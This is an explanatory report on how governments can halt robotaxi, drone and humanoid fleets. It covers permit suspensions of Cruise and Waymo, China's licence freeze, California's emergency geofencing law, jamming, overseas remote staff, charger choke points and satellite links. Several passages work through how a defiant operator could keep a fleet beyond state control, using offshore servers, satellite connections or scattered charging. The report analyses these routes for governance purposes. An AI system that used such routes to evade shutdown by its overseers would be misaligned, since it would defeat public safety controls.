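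Such a permit would bind a company only if the company could not remove the check from its own software. Someone else, such as the supplier of the vehicle's main computer chips, would have to control a part of the vehicle that the company could not replace quickly.

### Who holds the stop command?

In an ordinary robotaxi fleet, the operating company can order its cars to stop, as Waymo did during the San Francisco blackout. If a separate firm supplies the driving software, as Nuro does for Uber's Lucid cars, that firm may also be able to stop them. Uber could then lose the use of its fleet in a dispute with Nuro, even without government involvement.

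The host state usually cannot shut down a fleet itself and has to order someone else to do it. A proposed revision of China's road traffic law, which the legislature published for comment in August 2026, would let officials order manufacturers and importers to suspend an automated driving system that poses a safety risk, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The revision would also forbid anyone to change the driving function without authorisation, so a company that secretly programmed its cars to ignore a lost connection could be breaking the law. But a company willing to defy a suspension order might ignore that rule too. Chongqing's new law, in force since November, provides for a safety officer, rather than the police, to take over vehicles remotely through a cloud platform.

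RTHK's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions a "mandatory deactivation override" in China's new national standard. The June draft, as 贝壳财经 describes it, requires controls that let people inside the vehicle turn the driving system on and off. A passenger or police officer in the car could use these controls, but an official could not use them to stop 1,000 cars remotely.

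If the supplier is based in a foreign state, that state may have more influence than the host state. Ruter's main worry about the Norwegian buses was that somebody might one day order Yutong to disable them. It was less concerned that Yutong would do so for commercial reasons.

An intruder who broke into the system that sends fleet-wide commands could stop every car. China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, in force since January 2026, covers external connections and software updates. Operators can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide command, or by dividing the fleet so that no single command reaches all of it, but these precautions would also slow a legitimate emergency stop. Giving a government its own access to the stop command would create another set of accounts for intruders to attack. A successful attack at rush hour could leave thousands of cars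 standing in traffic.

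## How have governments stopped robot fleets so far?

Governments have stopped robotaxi fleets by giving orders to the companies that run them. Since 2023, officials in California and China have suspended permits, restricted them or refused to issue new ones, and the companies have complied. Since July 2026, police officers and emergency dispatchers in California have also been able to order driverless cars out of an area, but the company has to pass the order on to its cars. These cases show that a state can quickly stop a company that obeys the law, but they don't show what happens when a company refuses.

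| Halt | What officials used | Delay | What stopped | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California, October 2023 | Suspension of its permits | 22 days after a crash | All its driverless cars in the state | Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states too |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, April 2026 | Unclear | By the next day | The whole service in the city | Baidu returned to three districts in August |
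| New licences, China, April to July 2026 | A freeze that officials never announced | A few weeks | New cars, tests and cities | Rivals kept their existing services running |
| Waymo, California, November 2026 | A restriction added to its permit | 5 days after the last incident | Driverless trips on freeways | Waymo paused freeway rides in other states too |

### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run paid robotaxi rides at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. The DMV instead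 persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had played officials a video of the crash only up to the first stop, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

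Two days after the suspension, Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, where California's DMV has no authority. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and by the end of 2024 its owner, General Motors, had decided to stop funding the robotaxi business. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably not the only reason.

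California's DMV had taken a permit away once before, soon after a test car belonging to Pony.ai, which now operates in China, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that small rounding errors had shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. They accepted Pony.ai's software repair, which affected three vehicles. The DMV let the company back on the road in late 2022, but only with a safety driver in each car.

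### Wuhan and China's licence freeze

It isn't clear whether Baidu or the authorities decided to halt Apollo Go in Wuhan after the mass stoppage of 31 March 2026. The company's customer service confirmed the next day that all its cars in the city had stopped taking orders. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was pressing the company to fix its problems, according to FintecDaily. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, says the service was suspended while local authorities investigated. None of these accounts mentions a published order.

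About 100 cars had stalled, but Baidu took hundreds off the streets because of a safety review, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* reports. From early July, residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars driving around Wuhan again, some with safety drivers on board, and the service partly reopened to passengers in August.

A smaller Chinese service also stopped after accidents. The company Hello began a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, and in December another trapped a pedestrian underneath it. FintecDaily reports that Hello then suspended the service. A worker on the city's public hotline confirmed the suspension but could not say when it would end.

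The national response to Wuhan took longer. In April the ministries responsible for industry, police and transport called in officials from every city with a robotaxi or self-driving pilot. The ministries told local governments to review their programmes and improve safety monitoring. China also stopped issuing licences for Level 4 vehicles such as robotaxis. According to The Star, companies could no longer add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities.

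The freeze did not stop any cars already in service. Pony.ai told Bloomberg that it was operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and its rival WeRide gave a similar answer. Even if companies could not replace old cars, a freeze would take years to stop a fleet. If each car lasts five years and the cars are evenly spread in age, the fleet would lose 5 percent of its cars in three months and half of them in two and a half years.

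A licence freeze puts pressure on companies by threatening their plans for growth. Pony.ai and WeRide were not yet profitable and were counting on expansion. After news of the freeze, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9 percent. Shares in Pony.ai and WeRide fell about 2 percent, although neither company had anything to do with the Wuhan stoppage.

Chinese regulators had frozen approvals before, for a reason unrelated to safety. They did so for several months from late 2024, in response to protests that year by Wuhan residents who said Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. The 2026 freeze ended gradually after officials completed a review of the industry in late June. One of the first new permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

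The American government has no comparable power. Gioino (2026) points out in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the United States has no federal law on the safety of self-driving cars, and that a bill for one was still a draft in May 2026. The federal road safety regulator oversees recalls, but states issue the permits. California can therefore stop a fleet within its borders without waiting for Congress, but its orders don't apply in Arizona or Texas.

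### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled its software and resumed the rides in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

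On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, and the public learned of it six days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman as saying that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers testing as well as paid rides, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The company still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets across all its cities.

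Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only places outside California where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars run much the same software everywhere, so a fault in California could also cause a crash in Phoenix. Waymo would have found such a crash very hard to explain to regulators after the ban.

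New rules allowed the DMV to place such specific limits on Waymo. Since April 2026, it has been able to reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. The California State Assembly paper compares these powers to the voluntary cut that Cruise accepted in 2023. Officials can now act more easily because they no longer have to choose between shutting down a company's whole business and asking it to cut back voluntarily. According to the paper, the DMV had acted against only two companies since it first authorised self-driving cars. It used its new powers against Waymo less than seven months after adopting them.

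A company can challenge such an order but has to obey it in the meantime. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. A suspended fleet could stand idle for 26 days before the hearing. Santa Monica had no such power over Waymo's depots and had to wait eight months for a court order to close them at night.

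To get back on the freeways, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not said how long its review will take.

### Why the companies obeyed

Cruise and Waymo had much more to lose by defying the DMV than by obeying it. The DMV also controls the permit for Waymo's service on ordinary streets in California, so if Waymo had kept using the freeways, it would have risked losing that service and any chance to expand in the state. Chinese companies also depend on officials who can refuse to let them add cars or enter new cities.

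That incentive works only on a company that wants to keep its permits. A company that had already decided to use its fleet against the government would not care about next year's permit. The speed of these halts therefore shows how fast officials and law-abiding companies can act, but not how long police would need to stop the cars themselves, because they never had to try.

Officials also depended on the companies for information. Anyone can see a Waymo on a freeway, so that ban is easy to check. Cruise's daytime limit of 50 cars was much harder to check from outside, because an observer would have to count cars all over the city at once. The dispute over the crash video, which concerned what Cruise told officials, was the closest any of these cases came to resistance. Cruise stopped driving once the DMV suspended its permits.

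### Orders to clear an area

California's newest stopping power belongs to people at the scene of an emergency. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) lets police officers, firefighters and dispatchers send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which orders its driverless cars to leave or avoid a place. It works like this:

1. An official or agency tells the company that it wants to send such messages. The company has 30 business days to explain how.
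2. In an emergency, an official sends a message that identifies the place, for example by a street address or coordinates, and states how long the order will last at first.
3. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The official can extend the order if necessary.

These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026). Some parts of the DMV's new regulations take effect later.

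The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction, so the cars can take longer to leave. At 15 miles per hour, a car at the center of a zone with a one-mile radius needs at least another four minutes to get out, and much longer if the streets are jammed. The instruction also travels over the fleet's data link, so it can't reach a car that has lost its connection.

The California DMV had first proposed a broader rule, but commenters objected that it went further than the law. The department then changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. But its press release still describes a stricter rule, under which cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. A company whose cars break this rule may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen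 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The law also requires a company to answer a dedicated line for emergency services within 30 seconds while its cars are on public roads. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. Each car also needs a voice link that connects officials beside it to remote staff within 30 seconds. Heavy goods trucks are exempt from the voice link requirement, though the DMV can set its own rules for them.

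Waymo fell far short of that during the San Francisco blackout, but answering faster needn't take many staff. If each of the dispatchers' 31 calls had lasted five minutes, they would have taken one person about two and a half hours in total. Most of the calls probably came within a few hours, but a handful of people assigned only to these calls could have answered them promptly.

One part of the law lets police and firefighters stop or move some cars without help from remote staff. If a car has controls that let someone inside override the driving system, the company must give police and firefighters access to those controls and train them to use them. This works for a car that blocks a fire engine, but to stop a fleet, officers would have to do it one car at a time.

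Officers can also write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company normally has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV. According to the California State Assembly paper, the notice carries no set penalty, and it's unclear what the DMV will do with it.

### Closing the airspace to drones

A state can close airspace to all drones without contacting each company. In January 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration closed the airspace around the Los Angeles wildfires to aircraft that weren't part of the emergency response. Delivery companies have good reason to respect such closures because they need the agency's approval to fly.

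But closing airspace doesn't physically keep drones out. On 9 January a man flew a small drone into the closed area and hit a firefighting plane, making a hole in its wing. The plane landed safely but needed repairs. The man, who was a hobbyist and not a fleet operator, later pleaded guilty to a federal offence.

A manufacturer can help enforce an airspace closure by programming its drones not to enter restricted zones. DJI did this for years. A few days after the collision, it announced that its American customers would instead receive warnings, which they could dismiss. Closures that the drones' software once partly enforced now depend more on the pilot's compliance.

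### Could governments stop the cars themselves?

Goodall looked for cheaper ways to enforce a lockdown in a future where most cars drive themselves. His main example is Boston in April 2013, when officials asked residents to stay indoors for about 16 hours during the search for one of the marathon bombers. The state brought in 19,000 National Guard troops, and economists put the cost at $240 million to $333 million a day. With officers on 12-hour shifts, Boston has about one on duty for every 634 residents, while the usual standard for controlling a crowd is one for every 100. Self-driving cars might let a government keep people off the roads without posting officers throughout the city.

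He describes three technical methods and a fourth that depends on cooperation.

Jamming disrupts the radio signals that cars use to reach their company or find their position. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 prohibits state and local authorities from jamming signals, and states have repeatedly asked for exemptions. Federal agencies can jam signals with a waiver, and officials have acknowledged doing so during the 2009 presidential inauguration to block remote-controlled bombs. Jamming can also cut off ordinary phones, including those of people calling for an ambulance. How much it would slow a fleet depends on what the cars do when they lose their connection.

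A government could also close roads on digital maps. Transport agencies already send road closures to navigation services automatically. Many self-driving cars use a much more detailed map to work out where they are. A company could draw a barrier on that map, and its cars would not cross it even if their sensors detected an open road. But the government would usually need the company's help to change the detailed map.

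The third method uses physical markers, such as traffic cones and police tape, which the software treats as a closed road. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets. But more recently, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept entering closed construction zones. Gioino describes a Waymo that drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026. Another drove into an active crime scene in Los Angeles and could not follow an officer's directions to leave. Markers may stop many cars, but a government could not count on them to stop a whole fleet, even if its owner was trying to obey.

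A human driver can defeat all three methods by taking the wheel, unless the car has no manual controls. Remote drivers might also help, although jamming could cut them off too. An operator with enough drivers could therefore keep some of its cars moving.

The simplest way to stop a fleet is to get the company that runs it to cooperate, and there are few companies to persuade. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise drove 99 percent of the driverless miles in California. Cruise has since closed its service, and the California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company that still has a permit for public service. Goodall thinks companies might well help in a crisis. He notes that YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit worked with police to remove a video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting within minutes.

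### The risk of abuse

Goodall worries that governments would lock down cities more often, for longer and over wider areas if doing so became easy. At present, they need either broad public support or many police and troops, and usually both. In Boston they had public support, and 91 percent of Massachusetts residents in one survey approved of the government's actions. But in a national poll taken during the search, 48 percent of Americans feared that the government would go too far. If officials could stop most cars with a few messages, they would have less need to persuade people to stay at home.

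He proposes several safeguards. Officials should first ask people to comply voluntarily. If they have to restrict travel, they should choose the smallest area and the shortest time that will work, and exempt medical emergencies and essential workers. Emergency powers should expire automatically unless renewed. He also argues that a decision affecting a whole city needs political judgement and should not be left to police commanders.

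California's geofencing law has some of these safeguards. It applies only to a sudden emergency that threatens life, health, property or essential services, and each message must state how long it will last. But it sets no maximum area or duration, and a dispatcher can send a message without asking an elected leader. Massachusetts, by comparison, requires two hours' notice before a mayor can impose a curfew.

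For now, the Californian law restricts only a few thousand driverless cars, and people inside the zone can still drive their own cars. If most cars belonged to a few driverless fleets, the same kind of message could stop much of a city from travelling. Ambulances, care workers and people trying to leave a dangerous area would need exceptions that the law doesn't specify.

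## What if the operators, servers or chargers are abroad or widely scattered?

A government can reach the cars on its own streets and the chargers they use, even if the remote staff and servers are in another country. Having staff and servers abroad therefore seldom puts a fleet beyond the government's control, though it makes an orderly recall of the cars harder. Scattered chargers are a bigger obstacle. Officials might stop a robotaxi fleet by closing four depots, but they would have to find hundreds of homes to stop one that charges from household sockets. In that case, the company's servers are usually easier to reach than the chargers, unless the servers are abroad.

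### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Waymo runs its remote assistance from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. According to Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, about half the agents work in the Philippines, where contractors and Waymo managers oversee them. The Event Response Team works only in the United States. Only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

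The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the other six companies in its inquiry uses overseas staff. Aurora, for example, employs its remote assistants in Pittsburgh and in Coppell, Texas.

In its letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) argued that overseas centres may be more vulnerable to "physical takeover by hostile actors", who could gain driver-like control of thousands of vehicles. It said staff there may be subject to foreign laws instead of American cybersecurity rules, and called for all such centres to be in the United States. Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

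In its defence, Waymo says its agents only give advice, which the car can refuse. It also says that, for security, agents log in with a hardware key on company devices, can't bring their own phones onto the operations floor and can use only the tools they have passed a test for. If one centre fails, the system passes its work to another.

Markey's warning gives a plausible number but describes an implausible kind of control. If attackers seized 35 agents' desks and spent 30 seconds on each request, they could send about 4,200 false answers an hour. Each answer would go to a car that had asked for help, and the car's software would check it before acting. That check can fail, as it did when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. Attackers could probably make cars break traffic laws and block streets until Waymo shut off the accounts. To drive cars into people at speed, they would have to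 break into the driving software, which the agents' tools don't give access to, whichever country the agents work in.

### The United States and Waymo

The American government can reach almost everything that Waymo's domestic fleet needs. The depots, chargers, phone networks, managers, and centres in Arizona and Michigan are all in the country. The government would need help from the Philippines only to enter the offices there. The two countries have a treaty on legal assistance, but it mainly helps prosecutors gather evidence, and requests under such treaties often take months.

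Closing the two American centres would not stop the fleet. If half of the 70 agents on duty are in the Philippines, 35 would remain, and the 3,000 cars in the earlier example would keep only 25 of them busy. By the Erlang C formula, about one request in 25 would wait, for three seconds on average. Losing the Event Response Team would matter more over time, because nobody would arrange towing after a crash.

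American officials could block the work of Waymo's agents in the Philippines without entering their offices. The agents' advice travels through Waymo's systems, which check every login, so anyone who controlled those systems could lock out all the Philippine agents at once. If the company refused to cooperate, officials could still cut off the cars' mobile connections inside the United States.

The Philippine government could also close the offices, even if Washington objected. The American centres would then have to take over with the same 35 agents. Both countries can therefore interfere with Waymo's remote staff, but neither can remove all of them by closing offices on its own territory.

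### Singapore and a foreign fleet

Waymo plans to start a service in Singapore by 2028, its first in Southeast Asia, according to Reuters' *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Singapore in 2028* (2026). Waymo told Markey that it will use both local and international remote staff as it expands around the world.

Singapore could stop such a fleet without help. Its government controls the permit, can send police to any depot on the island, and can order local companies to cut off the chargers and mobile connections. The fleet could not easily drive to chargers elsewhere, because the only two road crossings out of the country lead to Malaysia and have border checks. Without chargers, half of a busy fleet would stop within seven or eight hours, according to the earlier estimate.

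Singapore would need American help to reach Waymo's software engineers and any servers in the United States. It could order Waymo's local managers to recall the cars, but the managers might not have the technical means to do so. If Waymo's headquarters refused to help, Singapore would have to tow the cars away or wait for their batteries to run down.

Running the seized cars as a taxi service would be even harder, because they might not start without a login from a foreign server, and the government would have no one to maintain the software.

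The company's home government could also order it to stop serving another country. Washington could forbid Waymo to serve Singapore, just as Norwegian officials feared someone might order Yutong to disable Oslo's buses. Foreign suppliers have already cut off customers for political reasons. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned it. India had imposed no sanctions of its own. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. The refinery kept running, but the company lost tools it used every day.

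### A city facing a company from elsewhere

A city has much less power over a fleet than a country does, even if the fleet's depots, chargers, servers and operators are all under the same national government. It can send police to stop cars and can enforce its land-use rules. Whether it can cut off electricity depends on who owns the utility. Austin owns its electric utility, while San Francisco depends mainly on a private company that the state regulates. Neither city controls the permits for self-driving vehicles. California's state agencies issue them, and Texas forbids its cities to regulate these vehicles.

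A small city can't control where the cars charge either. Santa Monica covers only about eight square miles, so robotaxis that lost their chargers there could reach Los Angeles in minutes. To keep them from charging, Santa Monica would need help from neighbouring cities or the state.

Santa Monica would also need outside help to reach Waymo's remote staff in Arizona and Michigan. A Californian court can give orders to Waymo, which has its headquarters in the state, and courts elsewhere in the country generally have to respect its judgments. This is enough if Waymo obeys the orders. If it doesn't, police would have to enter the centres, and Santa Monica's officers have no authority in Phoenix.

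The federal government can act in every state, so a city with federal support can reach nearly everything the fleet depends on. The city would be in a much weaker position if the federal government wanted to keep the fleet running. It could close streets and lock depot gates, but it might then face federal lawsuits or even federal officers.

### Rules about people

American lawmakers have tried to keep remote staff in the country, and Florida already has such a requirement. The legislation on the Florida Senate's website defines a remote human operator as someone who "engages or monitors" a vehicle from elsewhere, and requires that person to be physically in the United States and hold an American driving licence. Waymo serves Miami, but it says its agents neither drive nor continuously monitor its cars, which could put its staff in the Philippines outside this definition, though a court might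 disagree.

A broader requirement for trucks has stalled in Congress. The BUILD America 250 Act would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be in the United States or one of its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 (Office of Congressman Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*). But the full House had neither debated nor voted on it by 6 November 2026, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought it unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January. The Democrat expected to lead the committee in the new Congress wants to use the bill as a starting point for a new one.

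The bill would change little for trucking companies that already keep remote assistance in the United States, such as Aurora and Houston's Bot Auto. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reports that Bot Auto has promised to do so permanently. The bill would also require remote assistants to hold a licence to drive commercial vehicles, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. That might matter more, because a company that lost its remote assistants could not lawfully ask its engineers to fill in unless they held the licence too.

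Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required self-driving vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The Act's definition doesn't specify which country that person must work in, so it doesn't guarantee that German police can reach them.

A defiant company could ignore a location rule, just as it could ignore a permit. But the rule can still help a government if the company obeyed it in earlier years, because its trained staff would be inside the country and hiring and training a foreign team would take weeks or months.

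### Rules about software and data

The United States also restricts foreign technology in cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against certain vehicles, hardware and software linked to China or Russia. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* explains that companies from those countries may have to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. BIS also fears that an adversary could manipulate vehicles remotely.

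Since 17 March 2026, the software restrictions have barred carmakers from selling new cars with connectivity or automated driving software from Chinese or Russian entities unless they have an authorisation, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). Ford has asked for an authorisation so that it can keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus, which has software installed in China, according to Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026).

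The rule has two large gaps. It covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which excludes heavy trucks, and BIS notes that it doesn't apply to vehicles already on the road. Vimal (2026), in *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, reported on 4 December that members of both parties had agreed on legislation that would phase in wider bans from January 2027. The legislation could affect Waymo's new Ojai, because the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the vehicle and Waymo adds its own driving system. A ban on new cars would slow the fleet's growth but would not stop the cars Waymo already has.

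These restrictions make it harder for a foreign government to stop or misuse American cars, but they don't give American officials any new way to stop an American company.

China's data rules do more to bring a fleet's servers within the state's reach. Since October 2021, companies have had to store "important" vehicle data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. This data includes video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates. Robotaxis record such video all day. The rules particularly affect foreign companies. Tesla set up a data centre in China in 2021, and Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company take training video out of the country.

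China is adding to these rules. Two mandatory standards on the location data that connected vehicles collect and process take effect on 1 October 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A third standard, on vehicle data security, is still a draft, with public comments due by 19 December 2026.

China wrote these rules to protect sensitive information, but they also leave more of a company's computers where Chinese police can find them. A company could still store its video in Shanghai and send commands to its cars from California. A government that wants to be able to seize the controls would have to require the dispatch and login servers to be in the country too.

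### Scattered chargers

The further a fleet's charging sites are spread, the more of them officials have to close. Suppose a fleet has k equal sites that normally run at a share u of their capacity, and that its robots can use any site that stays open. To cut the fleet's work to less than half, officials have to close more than

k × (1 − u/2)

sites. For five depots at half load, this gives 3.75, so they have to close four. For 100 small sites at half load, they have to close 76.

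The table applies the four choke-point tests to the charging sites of four hypothetical fleets of 1,000 robots each, and then to the servers that any of these fleets might use. The first fleet is made up of robotaxis based at five depots. The second is made up of private cars whose owners lend them to a taxi network when they don't need them, as Tesla has planned since 2016. The third has delivery drones at 100 small bases, and the fourth has humanoids kept in separate homes.

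| Support | How concentrated? | Can the state reach it? | How fast does its loss take effect? | How easily can the operator replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi depots | 5 sites | Yes | Within hours | Public chargers in hours, a new depot in a year or more |
| Private cars' home chargers | 1,000 homes | Yes, but only home by home | Within hours of driving | Any public charger |
| Drone bases | 100 sites | Yes, once officials find them | In under an hour, or longer with spare batteries | A van with a generator, perhaps in a day |
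| Humanoids' household sockets | 1,000 homes | Yes, but only home by home | In about five hours | The nearest working socket |
| Central servers | A few data centres | Only if they are in the country | In seconds to hours, depending on the software | In minutes if a copy runs elsewhere, otherwise days |

Home charging has a weakness that depots don't, because many homes have smart meters that let the utility cut the power remotely. With a list of addresses, the utility could cut power to 500 homes in minutes. That would also shut off the families' lights and fridges, and perhaps someone's medical equipment. The cars could still use public chargers.

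Officials might also struggle to compile the list. They can get car owners' addresses from the vehicle registry, but humanoids have no such registry, so the company's customer records may be the only complete source. Officials couldn't identify the robots from electricity bills. A humanoid that works around the clock needs about 10 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly a third of what an average American home uses, and an air conditioner can use that much.

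Drone bases are easier to find, since anyone can watch where the drones land, but they are small. Ten FlyCarts each making 20 flights a day would draw less than 40 kilowatts on average, which a rented generator can supply. A company could move such a base to another car park overnight.

When private owners plug in and clean the cars, the company runs a risk that it doesn't run with paid depot workers, because owners can withdraw their cars at any time. If the company defied the government, many owners would probably take their cars back, especially if officials threatened to cancel their registrations. A few loyal employees are enough to plug in a depot's cars, but the company needs 500 owners to stay if it is to keep half of a fleet of 1,000 private cars.

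### From the depot to the server

A fleet with scattered chargers can still depend on central software. The 1,000 private cars would receive their bookings from the network's servers, and the company would send them all the same updates. In Wuhan, Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads far apart, probably because they lost access to one cloud platform.

New rules may give private cars a similar central link. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that China will require new cars with driver assistance to record data and allow constant safety monitoring and remote management. If that link can also disable the assistance software, officials working through a handful of manufacturers could stop many thousands of cars from driving themselves, though their owners could still drive them by hand.

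For a scattered fleet, then, the servers are a better choke point than the chargers if the servers are in the country and the robots really need them. Neither condition is guaranteed. A company can copy its software to a data centre abroad long before any dispute. Waymo's figures suggest that this would barely affect the cars, since a message takes about a tenth of a second longer to travel between a car and the Philippines than between a car and the American centres. Depots can't be moved abroad, because the cars have to drive to them.

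If the servers are abroad, the state can still order domestic phone companies to block the fleet's connection, but this works only if the robots stop when they lose it. Humanoids that carry all their software and a week's instructions could keep working, though they could not report problems or receive changes to their instructions.

### Satellite links

A fleet can avoid the local phone companies by connecting through satellites. SpaceX's smallest consumer Starlink terminal is about the size of a laptop and draws roughly 25 to 40 watts, far less than the 1,500 watts assumed for a robotaxi's sensors, computers and air conditioning. It is fast enough to send video to remote staff. But it needs a clear view of the sky, so a car would lose the link in tunnels and garages and sometimes between tall buildings.

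Newer satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones and might reach some cars' existing modems, in which case the company would not need to fit a terminal to every car. These links are much slower. They could deliver a list of destinations, which is no larger than a text message, but would have difficulty carrying video from several cameras.

A satellite link replaces several local phone companies with one of the few satellite operators that offer such a service. A state's influence over that operator depends on what the operator owns or earns in the country. In August 2024, a Brazilian judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X. Starlink at first refused because the same judge had frozen its Brazilian bank accounts in a related dispute, but it agreed to comply within days. It could have lost its customers and licence in Brazil.

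Iran had no comparable hold on the company. It has outlawed unlicensed Starlink terminals, but by most estimates smugglers have brought in tens of thousands. A government without such a hold has to find the terminals or jam their signals. It could spot an antenna on a robotaxi's roof fairly easily, but a terminal on the balcony of a house with a humanoid robot inside looks like any other customer's.

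Satellites would therefore help a foreign company in a hostile country more than an American company in a dispute with the US government, which could order SpaceX to disconnect the fleet. Tesla is unusual because Elon Musk also runs SpaceX. If he used a fleet of Teslas to defy the government, officials would have to order another of his companies to cut the fleet's satellite link.

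## How much of their own upkeep can robots do?

Many robots can charge themselves and clear some of their own software faults, and a few humanoids change their own batteries. People still plug in robotaxis, replace worn parts and fetch stranded cars. Self-maintaining robotics, in which robots charge, clean, diagnose and repair themselves or each other without human help, would let a fleet keep running through a staff walkout, but a long power cut would still stop it.

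| Job | How far automation has got | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Routine for warehouse robots and docked drones, planned for robotaxis | Plug in the cars |
| Battery swapping | Pilots and early factory use with humanoids | Deal with failed swaps |
| Cleaning | Routine for sensors and car bodies, demonstrated for cabins | Clean the cabins |
| Diagnosis | Routine for faults that software can detect | Trace the others |
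| Part replacement | Laboratory demonstrations | Nearly all of it |
| Recovery | Some humanoids can stand up after a fall | Fetch stranded cars |
| Help requests | The car's software solves most of them | Answer the rest |

### Humanoids that change their own batteries

The Chinese company UBTech advertises its Walker S2 as the first humanoid that can swap its own battery, which it does within three minutes. The robot carries two batteries and changes them with both arms.

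Atlas, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, is about as fast. According to *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Robot Can Change Its Own Battery* (Gonzales, 2026), the robot returns to a battery station, replaces its empty battery in under three minutes and goes back to work. A battery lasts about four hours in typical use and two in heavy lifting, and an ordinary recharge takes 90 minutes. In typical use, Atlas could therefore work 23.7 hours a day with swapping, instead of 17.5. A factory that wanted 100 Atlas robots working around the clock would need to buy 102 with swapping and 138 without.

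Quick battery swaps are only useful to an unattended fleet if they almost never fail. The makers' figures cover speed, not reliability. An Atlas in typical use needs about six swaps a day. If one swap in 100 left the robot stuck with nobody to help, the decay formula used earlier for breakdowns shows that half the fleet would stop within 12 days. With one failure in 1,000, it would take almost four months for half the fleet to stop. Either rate would be a minor nuisance in a factory with people there to help.

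The S1, from the Beijing company Galbot, is probably the robot furthest into real work. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*, it runs for up to eight hours and swaps its own batteries, and the battery maker CATL says it already moves and picks materials on CATL's production lines. CATL is Galbot's customer and partner, so it has an interest in reporting favorably on the robot.

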